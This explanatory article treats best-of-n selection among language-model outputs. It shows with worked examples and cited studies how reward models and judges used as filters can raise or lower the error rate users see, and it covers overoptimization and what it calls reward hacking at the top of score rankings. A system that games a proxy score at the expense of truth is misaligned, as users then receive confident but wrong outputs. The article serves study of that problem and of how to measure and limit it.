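# How Selecting Among Many AI Outputs Changes the Error Rate Users See

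## Background: the pool, the filter and the error rate of what is shown

Many AI systems write several outputs for one request and show the user only one. A question-answering system may draft sixteen answers and return the one that a scoring program rates highest. A publisher may ask a language model for ten headlines and keep the one that drew the most clicks in a trial. This selection can raise or lower how often people see false or unsupported statements, even though the model stays the same.

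### Why systems generate many candidates and show one

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request produces different outputs on different tries, and some are better than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A single attempt by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, is right 27% of the time on average. With ten attempts, at least one is right on 61% of the problems, and with enough attempts this rises to 98%. But a system still has to pick out the right answer, and one that simply submits the most common answer levels off near 43%.

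A better way of choosing can therefore improve results considerably. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, drew many responses from Google's Gemini v1.5 Pro, had the model check its own responses for correctness, and kept the best. This raised its scores on popular reasoning benchmarks above those of o1-Preview, a model OpenAI built for reasoning. With headlines, adverts and political messages, there is usually no single right answer, and the motive for selecting is plainer. The operator wants the version that appeals most to readers.

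The candidate pool is the set of all outputs that a system generates for one request. The filter is whatever picks from this pool, which may be a scoring model, a software test, or people's clicks and ratings. The proxy score is the number the filter uses to choose. It stands in for the quality the operator wants, which is usually too slow or too expensive to measure for every candidate. The simplest procedure, best-of-n, generates n candidates and shows the one with the highest proxy score.

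Two kinds of filter are common. An LLM judge is a language model that the operator prompts to rate or compare outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict how good an output is, usually using records of which outputs people preferred. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model's score with a "ground truth reward", which is what people actually value in an output and which nobody can observe directly. The paper defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model puts in the same order as the ground truth does. This accuracy is a poor guide to how the reward model performs at the very top of the ranking, where best-of-n selects its output.

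### What counts as an error

Faithfulness is agreement with the source an output claims to report, and factual accuracy is agreement with the world. The two are easy to confuse, but an output can fail at one and not the other. A summary that correctly repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but inaccurate. Adding a true detail that the newspaper never printed makes a summary unfaithful without making it inaccurate.

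The pool error rate is the share of generated candidates that are unfaithful or false, whichever matters in a given case. The shown error rate is the same share among the outputs that reach users. If a system picks a candidate at random, the two rates are equal. A false positive is a wrong candidate that the filter passes. The shown error rate depends on how common false positives are relative to correct candidates that pass.

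The shown error rate has been measured for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single-fact claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, were not mentioned on any cited page, such as a claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale at a particular vendor. Another 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the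 remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per overview. About 11% of claims were unsupported, but an overview contained about thirteen claims on average, and 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Both figures fairly describe the same material, but a comparison between a pool and what users see has to use the same unit for both.

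The 11.0% figure is better read as a high estimate for this sample than as a midpoint. The labelling looks sound. Two human annotators rechecked 100 of the verdicts, including 60 in which the model had found a claim unsupported, and upheld all 60. But the checker lacked some of the cited text, because Xu and colleagues did not collect any from social-media and video sites. Many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page, and if those pages backed all of these claims, the rate would fall to roughly 5.3%. For weather queries, the forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them, so a correct temperature looked invented.

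It is also purely a shown error rate. The results page doesn't reveal whether Google drafts several overviews and keeps one, or how accurate any discarded drafts were. An outside audit can measure how often users see unsupported claims, but finding out whether selection raised or lowered that rate requires examining the pool.

Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness, not factual accuracy. Other tests of the same product suggest that the two can differ widely. In early 2026 Oumi, a company that makes tools for building and checking AI models, ran a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA through Google. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully backed by their cited sources. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi also sorted 4,876 individual claims and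 found that 29% were unsupported but were in overviews with a correct answer, 4% were unsupported and in overviews with a wrong answer, and another 4% were supported but in overviews with a wrong answer. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, when Google changed the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers without full support from the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%.

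Citation support and accuracy were also almost uncorrelated in AI overviews for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, checked the overviews' statements against their cited pages, and graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements. The correlation between an overview's support and its medical score was 0.01 overall and 0.06 among the shorter questions. A filter that picks the best-supported summary would therefore not necessarily pick the most accurate one, or vice versa.

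These health figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier audit, which found support for 94.8% of claims in health overviews. The questions must explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used long and often complicated questions. The checkers also differed. The one Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than human readers, so they corrected its raw figure of 47.1% upwards. An error rate depends on the questions and the method of checking as much as on the system, so we can learn almost nothing about selection by comparing a pool error rate from one study with a shown error rate from another.

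### A worked example

Suppose that a system writes news summaries and that 10% of them are wrong. Some summaries are striking, meaning that they make a reader stop and look. Invented details can be more dramatic than real ones, so suppose that 20% of the right summaries are striking and 50% of the wrong ones are. The filter shows a striking summary if the pool contains one, picking at random if there are several, and otherwise shows any of the plain ones. It does not check whether a summary is right.

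Out of 1,000 generated summaries, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Among the right ones, 180 are striking, as are 50 of the wrong ones. So 50 of the 230 striking summaries, or 21.7%, are wrong. The other 770 are plain, and 50 of them, or 6.5%, are wrong.

If the system generates a single candidate, the filter has nothing to choose between and the shown error rate is the pool error rate, 10%. Now let it generate five. The chance that all five are plain is 0.77 multiplied by itself five times, or 27.1%. In that case the user sees a plain summary, which is wrong 6.5% of the time. In the other 72.9% of cases the user sees a striking one, which is wrong 21.7% of the time. The weighted average is

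0.271 × 6.5% + 0.729 × 21.7% = 17.6%.

An audit of the model's raw output would still find errors in one output in ten, but more than one in six of the outputs users see are wrong. As the number of candidates grows, the pool almost always contains something striking, and the shown error rate rises slowly towards a limit of 21.7%.

These results depend on the assumption that wrong summaries are striking more often than right ones. If only 5% of the wrong ones are striking, perhaps because the model's errors tend to be muddled and dull, the same filter lowers the shown error rate, to 5.9% with five candidates. If strikingness is unrelated to error, so that 20% of both kinds are striking, the rate stays at 10% however many candidates the system generates.

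| Share of wrong candidates that are striking (right ones: 20%) | 1 candidate | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The limit follows a simple rule, which is easiest to state in odds. In the pool there is 1 wrong summary for every 9 right ones. The filter favours wrong summaries over right ones by a factor of 50% to 20%, or 2.5. Multiply the two and there are 2.5 wrong summaries for every 9 right ones among the striking, which is 2.5 out of 11.5, or 21.7%. In general, if ε is the pool error rate, f the share of wrong candidates with the feature that the filter looks for, and t the share of right candidates with it, then

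limit of the shown error rate = εf / (εf + (1 − ε)t).

The limit is above the pool error rate when f is larger than t, and below it when f is smaller. Iyengar derives the same limit for filters that accept or reject candidates, such as software tests. The false-positive rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether a filter raises or lowers the error rate. A filter that passes half of all wrong candidates still lowers the error rate if it passes 95% of the right ones. A filter that passes only 2% of the wrong candidates raises it if it passes just 1% of the right ones.

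The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent. In practice a model often produces near-copies of the same output, and five copies of one summary give the filter no more choice than a single summary. A real pool may therefore behave like a smaller pool of independent candidates.

### The general formula for best-of-n

Most filters give a score on a fine scale instead of a yes or no. Suppose all the outputs the model might write for a request are ranked by proxy score, and let u be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). An output at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the model writes. Let e(u) be the error rate among outputs at place u. The curve e(u) fully describes how error varies with score, rising where higher-scoring outputs are more often wrong and falling where they are less often wrong.

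The winner among n candidates lies at or below u only if all n of them do, and the chance of that is u multiplied by itself n times, uⁿ. The rate at which this chance grows with u is n uⁿ⁻¹, so this is how densely winners fall at each place in the ranking. Averaging the error curve with these weights gives

shown error rate = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ e(u) du.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the same weights in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to study how the winner's true quality changes with n. Iyengar proves an equivalent formula for the chance that the winner is right.

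When n is 1, the weight is the same everywhere and the integral is the average of e(u), which is the pool error rate. As n grows, the weight shifts from the lower and middle parts of the ranking to the top. The output shown comes from the top tenth of scores 10% of the time with one candidate, 41% with five, 65% with ten, and 99.5% with fifty. With fifty candidates, the error rate users see therefore depends almost entirely on the error rate among the outputs the filter scores highest. The striking summaries are a special case in which e(u) has only two levels, 6.5% over the bottom 77% of the ranking and 21.7% over the rest.

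Because the weight moves as n changes, the same filter can help at one value of n and do harm at another. Suppose a filter works well over most of its range but is unreliable at the top. In the bottom half of the ranking, 14% of outputs are wrong. Above that, up to the last hundredth, 5% are wrong. In the top hundredth, which collects outputs that happen to exploit some quirk of the scoring, 55% are wrong. The pool error rate is again 10%. Showing the best of five lowers the error rate to 7.7%, so an operator who tested the system at that size would be pleased with it. With ten candidates the rate is 9.8%, almost no better than the pool, and with a hundred it is 36.7%. Selection so strong that the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls is called overoptimization.

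The filter in this example would still score a right output above a wrong one in about 60% of random pairs. That is clearly better than chance, but it doesn't show what happens at n = 100. Pairwise accuracy, as Razin and colleagues define it, can mislead in this way because it averages over the whole ranking, while best-of-n with a large n uses only the very top. The top is also the hardest part to measure, because few outputs score that high. Iyengar had this problem when forecasting the success of top-scoring patches on a set of software-repair tasks. A forecast from the observed upper tail of the scores was about 5 points too high, and one that assumed a bell-shaped tail was 7 points too low. Iyengar writes that whether top-scoring candidates are right more often than the rest "is an empirical question".

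### Averages over many requests

The formula describes a single request, but operators and auditors see averages over thousands. Requests differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect of any filter. A model with a 10% pool error rate might get one summary in ten wrong on every request or, at the extreme, get every summary right on nine requests and every summary wrong on the tenth. In the second case, no filter can raise or lower the shown error rate from 10%, because no pool contains both right and wrong candidates.

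An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows most of this in real data. It used 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 32 answers to each from one small model. An answer picked at random was wrong 79.1% of the time. A filter that checked only whether the answer followed the requested format gave an error rate of 78.7%, almost the same, because format had little to do with correctness. This case corresponds to the middle row of the table above. A perfect filter could lower the error rate only to 22.8%, because all 32 answers were wrong on that share of the questions.

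The experiment then flipped some of the perfect filter's verdicts at random. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the error rate among the outputs shown was 46.9%. With 30% flipped, it was 71.3%, so the filter was weak but still better than picking at random. With half flipped, it was no better than picking at random.

In the 30% case, where 30% of the filter's verdicts are flipped, the filter passes 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If every question had the same pool, with 79.1% of answers wrong, the limit rule would predict a shown error rate of about 62%. The measured rate was nine points higher because the questions vary in difficulty, and the filter can do nothing on the hopeless ones and has little left to do on the easy ones. Unequal difficulty also weakens the effect of harmful filters, so a calculation from average rates, like the one for the striking summaries, will tend to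 overstate the damage when errors cluster on particular requests.

### An overrated winner is not necessarily a wrong one

People discussing selection often confuse the claim that the winner is worse than its score suggests with the claim that it is more likely to be wrong than a candidate picked at random. They sometimes offer evidence for the first as if it established the second.

The first claim is that best-of-n selection is subject to the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the more candidates a system scores, the more likely it is to pick one whose score is far above its true quality. This happens even if the scores are right on average, because picking the highest score tends to favor candidates whose scores happen to be too high.

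A small example shows why the second claim does not follow. Suppose half of all candidates have a true quality of 50 and half have a true quality of 60. The filter's score is the true quality plus or minus 10, depending on a coin toss, so it is noisy but unbiased. Candidates of quality 50 are wrong 15% of the time and those of quality 60 are wrong 5% of the time, regardless of the toss. The pool then has an average quality of 55 and an error rate of 10%.

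When users see the highest-scoring of five candidates, its score averages 67.3 but its true quality averages only 57.9. The score therefore overstates quality by more than nine points, an effect known as the winner's curse. The winner is still better than a typical candidate, and it is wrong 7.1% of the time instead of 10%. With a very large pool, the overstatement grows to ten points while the error rate falls to 5%.

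The error rate can also rise without a winner's curse. In the example of the striking summaries, if the filter measures strikingness perfectly, the winner is exactly as striking as its score indicates, so there is no winner's curse in strikingness. The shown error rate still rises from 10% to 17.6% with five candidates, because more striking summaries are more often wrong. Finding out whether the winner's score is inflated requires measuring the same quality again in fresh conditions. To find out whether selection has raised the error rate, one has to check winners and random candidates from the same pools for errors, using the same method, and compare the results.

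## Picking the answer with the highest reward-model score

Comparing winners with random candidates takes many human judgments, because the differences are often small and every value of n needs its own comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a second reward model. Its experiments, run at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-3 family, which are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Most later work on best-of-n still starts from the curve the paper reported.

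### A reward model in the place of human raters

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences while developing InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model because the experiment treated its scores as the truth. They had it choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, kept a tenth of the pairs for checking, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, a proxy scored them all, and the gold model scored the answer that the proxy had rated highest.

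As n grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising. Its gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that it closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

counted from the average score of the unselected answers. Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model writes unaided, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β how quickly further selection eats into the gain. They settled on this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held. That is a good test of the formula, though only in this one setting.

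The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, take each output that users now see, work out how many times likelier selection has made it, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs shown. If selection changes nothing, the result is zero. Under best-of-n, an output at place u in the score ranking becomes n uⁿ⁻¹ times likelier, which is the weight from the general formula above. The logarithm of this is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winners log u averages −1/n, so

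KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.64 for four candidates, 3.6 for a hundred, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for sixty thousand. These values don't depend on the subject matter or the quality of the reward model.

The fitted curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 candidates. The winner becomes worse than a random answer only beyond d = 4, which takes about 24 million. A system can therefore be well past its best n and still show better answers than it would without selection. The peak is also very sensitive to the proxy. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves it from 147 candidates to about 1,400.

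In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies allowed more selection before quality declined. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. When Gao and colleagues used a model five times as large to write the answers, it gained less from selection, presumably because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

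Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may give very long answers high scores even where the extra length no longer helps. Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus an independent, bell-shaped error, the expected gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of every rise in the proxy score.

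The gold score predicts which answer people would prefer. Nobody in this experiment checked whether answers were true or agreed with a source. The gold score could fall because the winning answers had become padded or evasive, even if they contained no more false statements. False statements could also become more common while the gold score was still rising, if raters tended not to notice them. Gao and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that labellers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Their experiment is good evidence of overoptimization, but it doesn't measure the error rate in the answers shown to users.

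### Where the error rate turns

For a filter that is unreliable only at the very top, like the earlier one, the turn can come at a much smaller n. Suppose that 20% of outputs are wrong in the lower half of the scores, 5% from there to the 99th percentile, and 60% in the top 1%. The quantile formula then gives

shown error rate = 0.20 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.05 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.60 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The three terms cover winners that score in the lower half, in the top hundredth and in between. The shown error rate is 13.1% with one candidate, falls to 8.1% with four and then climbs to 39.9% with a hundred. By n = 16 it is already at least as high as with one candidate.

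| Where 60% of outputs are wrong | n = 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 13.1% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 13.2% | 39.9% | 60.0% |
| Top 0.1% of scores | 12.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 39.8% |

The error rate is lowest with four candidates because a fifth raises it slightly on average, whereas the fourth still clearly lowers it. The fifth changes the output only if it outscores the first four. The chance that it lifts the winner out of the lower half is 0.5⁴ × 0.5, or 3.1%, and this lowers the error rate by 15 points, for an average reduction of 0.47 points. The chance that it lifts the winner into the top hundredth is 0.99⁴ × 0.01, or just under 1%, and this raises the error rate by 55 points, for an average increase of 0.53 points.

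*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this calculation. It also shows that a defect in the top fraction δ of the scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. In the second row of the table, for example, the bad region is a tenth as wide, and the harm appears when n is roughly ten times as large.

### How many times the curve can turn

A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues states that, under certain conditions, average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. True reward is the quality that the proxy stands in for, and it must be bounded and not negative. The theorem applies to selection methods with an adjustable strength, such as n in best-of-n, that meet two conditions. When the strength increases, the ratio of an output's new probability of being selected to its old one must rise with its score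 across the whole ranking. The rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as the strength increases must also rise with the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by how true reward changes with score at the two ends of the ranking. If true reward rises with score at both ends, more selection always helps. If it falls at both ends, selection does harm from the start, as the filter for striking summaries did. In the regime they call reward hacking, shown in the table, true reward rises with score at the bottom and falls at the top, so quality first improves and then declines. In the reverse case, which they call reward grokking, quality first declines and then improves.

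As stated, however, the theorem is too strong, because it puts no condition on what happens to true reward in between. Suppose that only 1% of outputs in the top ten-thousandth of the first filter's scores in the table are wrong. The shown error rate still falls to 8.1% at n = 4, but it then climbs to about 57% near n = 450 and falls again, reaching 1.4% at n = 50,000. It changes direction twice even though every condition of the theorem holds. The proof appears to wrongly apply a rule about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

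Gui and colleagues prove the weaker claim that the curve of quality against n has at most as many turns as the curve of quality against score, because best-of-n can smooth turns away but cannot add any. It is therefore reasonable to assume a single turning point when quality rises with score up to some point and then declines. Nobody is likely to draw 50,000 candidates for a headline, so the exception matters less than the opposite mistake of assuming that an error rate that fell over the tested range will keep falling.

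### Choosing n

If the curve has one turning point, an operator can look for it. The procedure Khalaf and colleagues propose, HedgeTune, starts from a set of outputs that each have a proxy score and a true score. It replaces the proxy scores with places in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and then looks for the n at which a small increase would neither raise nor lower average true reward. Writing r(u) for the true reward at place u, this is the n that solves

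∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for outputs near the top of the ranking, which gain weight as n rises, and negative for those below, which lose weight. At n = 4, only outputs above the 78th percentile gain weight, and at n = 100, only those above the 99th do. At the best n, the amount added by outputs gaining weight exactly offsets the amount removed by outputs losing it. A standard root-finding routine solves this equation for n, and the result is rounded to a whole number. For the first filter in the table, the solution is 4.3, which rounds to 4.

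The true scores are the hardest part to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, using either a language model as judge or a better reward model that is too slow for everyday use. If the goal is to minimise false statements, the true score has to measure whether each output is faithful or accurate. Calibrating on a larger model's preference scores would find the n at which people like the outputs most, which may not be the n that minimises false statements. The labelled sample also has to include outputs from the top of the ranking. If the problem is in the top 1%, a random sample of a thousand outputs contains about ten of those, and a sample of a hundred may contain none.

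HedgeTune can also tune two alternatives to best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. This lets an operator keep a large pool without always taking the top-scoring candidate. Best-of-Poisson is ordinary best-of-n with n varied randomly around a chosen average. With that average as its only parameter, it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, but it offers no special protection against bad outputs with top scores. On the first filter in the table, its error rate is 8.8% with an average of four candidates and 39.8% with an average of one hundred, much like best-of-n.

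Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and deliberately made the proxy wrong, so that within its top few percent a higher score meant a lower true score. When the disagreement covered the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true reward from around n = 50. In the second, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where true reward declined, tuning avoided the decline. Where a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best setting was no selection at all. Neither result is about faithfulness, because the true reward in the first setting was the proxy score with its top end altered, and in the second it was again a preference score.

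### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

The quality of the highest-scoring output also depends on how the largest scoring errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, a very high score is hard to reach by luck alone, so the output is probably good. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score most likely comes from a very large error and provides almost no information about quality.

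Kwa and colleagues prove both halves of this under some further technical conditions. As the required score rises without limit, expected quality also rises without limit in the light-tailed case, provided quality has no upper bound. In the heavy-tailed case, expected quality returns to the average of the unselected outputs. Their paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

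If errors in the score are independent of whether an output is right, even the heaviest tail can only bring the shown error rate back up towards the pool error rate. That is bad, but less bad than the example in the table, where the shown error rate rises from 13.1% to 39.9%. Such a rise requires wrong outputs to be more likely than right ones to get extreme scores.

This can happen without heavy tails if the scoring is less consistent for wrong outputs than for right ones. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, that right outputs have bell-shaped scores averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong outputs have bell-shaped scores averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The score is clearly informative, since only 6.4% of outputs scoring above 1 are wrong. But the share that is wrong rises to 24.6% among outputs scoring above 3 and 65.2% among those scoring above 4. Gui and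 colleagues prove more generally that when scoring errors are bell-shaped but unequal in size, the very highest scores go to the outputs with the largest errors. In one of their simulations, best-of-n failed even though the score ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

The evidence on tails in real reward models is moderately reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to bell-shaped. A smaller model's scores on random strings also looked light-tailed. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, but the error may still depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it probably does.

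They also show that limiting KL divergence gives no protection when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can raise its average score enormously by producing a very few outputs with extremely high scores, which barely changes the divergence. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into their paper, Cassidy Laidlaw proved in 2025 that chi-squared divergence does limit the gap between proxy and true reward, given some minimum correlation between the two. This measure averages how many times likelier each shown output has become, rather than the logarithm of that ratio as KL divergence does, and subtracts one. For best-of-n it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. At n = 100 it is about 49, against a KL divergence of 3.6, so capping it effectively caps n fairly strictly.

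### How often reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues then tested how common such failures are. In their audit, they checked whether the highest-scoring answers are right more often than the average answer to the same prompts. The audit covered 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing Python programs. It used a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. The true reward here is whether the answer is correct, so the results are error rates in the sense used so far.

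The highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the programming task. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the error rate was lowest at n = 2 and had risen by 5.9 points at n = 32. With three others, adding even a second candidate raised the error rate. Showing the highest-scoring of 32 answers raised it by 16.5 points for Starling, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

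They then used half of the prompts to choose a cap on n and the other half to test whether the cap helped. The cap lowered the error rate by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. The audit predicted very well where a cap would help, but ordinary pairwise accuracy did almost as well, and the difference could easily be chance. Pairwise accuracy can mislead, as the earlier examples showed, but in this collection most of the reward models that failed on the highest-scoring answers were also poor at ranking in general.

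How a reward model's input is presented can matter as much as which model is used. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When it received the question and answer in the usual layout, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and barely declined afterwards. When it received the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. Part of this decline probably came from the changed layout, because hiding the question while keeping the usual layout produced no clear decline.

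Testing a pool of 32 can't rule out defects further up the ranking. The first filter in the table, whose bad region is confined to the top 1%, would visibly worsen results by n = 32, but the second would still look better than random selection. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating an improving curve beyond the largest pool tested. That advice seems right for any reward model.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

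An operator who wants a large pool can also use pessimistic selection, which lowers a candidate's score when there is reason to doubt the score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this well for answers like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward-model score and picked the answer with the highest adjusted score.

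One example of the penalty's effect comes from a word problem in which Sarah has 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond has half as much as Sarah. Among 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to a long, orderly solution that reached the wrong result because it halved David's amount instead of Sarah's. With the penalty, this answer ranked 996th.

The table gives error rates for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with an older reward model. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning questions, most of them not mathematical. The network that measures strangeness had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

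| Filter, according to Yu and colleagues | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 20.7% | 28.5% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Reward model with penalty | 17.4% | 18.9% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Penalty alone | 18.7% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 77.9% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also lowered the best error rate. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary-looking answer worked best, and adding the reward model's score made the results worse. Yu and colleagues explain that on questions much harder than its training data, the reward model gave high scores to answers that only looked like good ones. Ordinary-looking answers also tended to follow the required format, which may account for some of the gain. The penalty detects unusual answers, and whether these are also wrong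 depends on the task. An invented detail in a news summary can be written in an ordinary style, and the penalty would probably miss it.

Cautious selection also has a drawback when high scores are trustworthy, because it passes over some of the best answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared best-of-n with an established pessimistic rule that makes an output's chance of selection roughly proportional to its score. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with n up to 1,024, best-of-n tended to improve and then decline, while the pessimistic rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The paper's own method, which chooses between bold and cautious selection for each prompt, did better than both best-of-n and the pessimistic rule. The choice is based on the spread of the highest scores, and the method is more cautious when many candidates score close to the maximum.

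This approach has the advantage of needing no labels for each new prompt, but it is questionable how much scores alone can reveal. Gui and colleagues used the spread of top scores to predict where a cap on n would help, and the predictions were worse than a coin toss. They could not test Best-of-Tails itself on the same data, so the question is still open.

Choosing n well may be enough. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a selection rule by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output is preferred to a reference output. They prove that best-of-n with the right n does as well by this measure as any rule can, provided that the reward model ranks typical pairs well. They also prove that the older pessimistic rules can do much worse. Too large an n still does harm, and they propose a modified rule that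 prevents this. A win rate measures preference, so the theorem doesn't directly concern errors. But they also cite an earlier result for answers that are either right or wrong, where best-of-n with a well-chosen n is again optimal. For an operator concerned with error rates, that is a good reason to spend money on labels before a more elaborate filter.

### Selection compared with training and prompting

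Developers can also use reward-model scores to train the model itself or to rewrite a standing prompt. Gao and colleagues tested training alongside best-of-n and found that the gold score rose and then fell with both. Training moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When compared by proxy score, the two methods had similar gold scores, though training reached a somewhat higher peak.

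Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares all three with a calculation small enough to check by hand. A model can produce only five outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so a random output has an average true reward of 0.3085. The proxy scores rise in the order listed, so the rarest output scores highest despite its low true reward. Best-of-n raises the average to 0.680 at n = 8, when it usually picks the third output, the best of the five. By n = 100 the average is down to 0.290, slightly worse than no selection, and it falls towards 0.100 as n grows and best-of-n picks the rarest output more often.

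Wahi represents training by a formula that can shift probability towards high-scoring outputs without restriction. True reward peaks at 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at the strongest setting. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. It cannot concentrate entirely on the bad output, so true reward ends at 0.603. Prompting's apparent safety advantage over the other two methods depends on the proxy. A second proxy reverses the result by giving its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless. With this proxy, all three methods lower true reward from the start, and prompting ends at 0.042.

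These results are exact, but they rely on invented numbers and on formulas that greatly simplify real training and prompting. Wahi cites one case from a production system, in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The harm depends on where the scoring errors lie and how easily a method can reach them. Best-of-n can select a rare bad output only if it draws one, so a small n gives some protection against rare errors but very little against common ones.

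## Picking the change that tested best: the winner's curse

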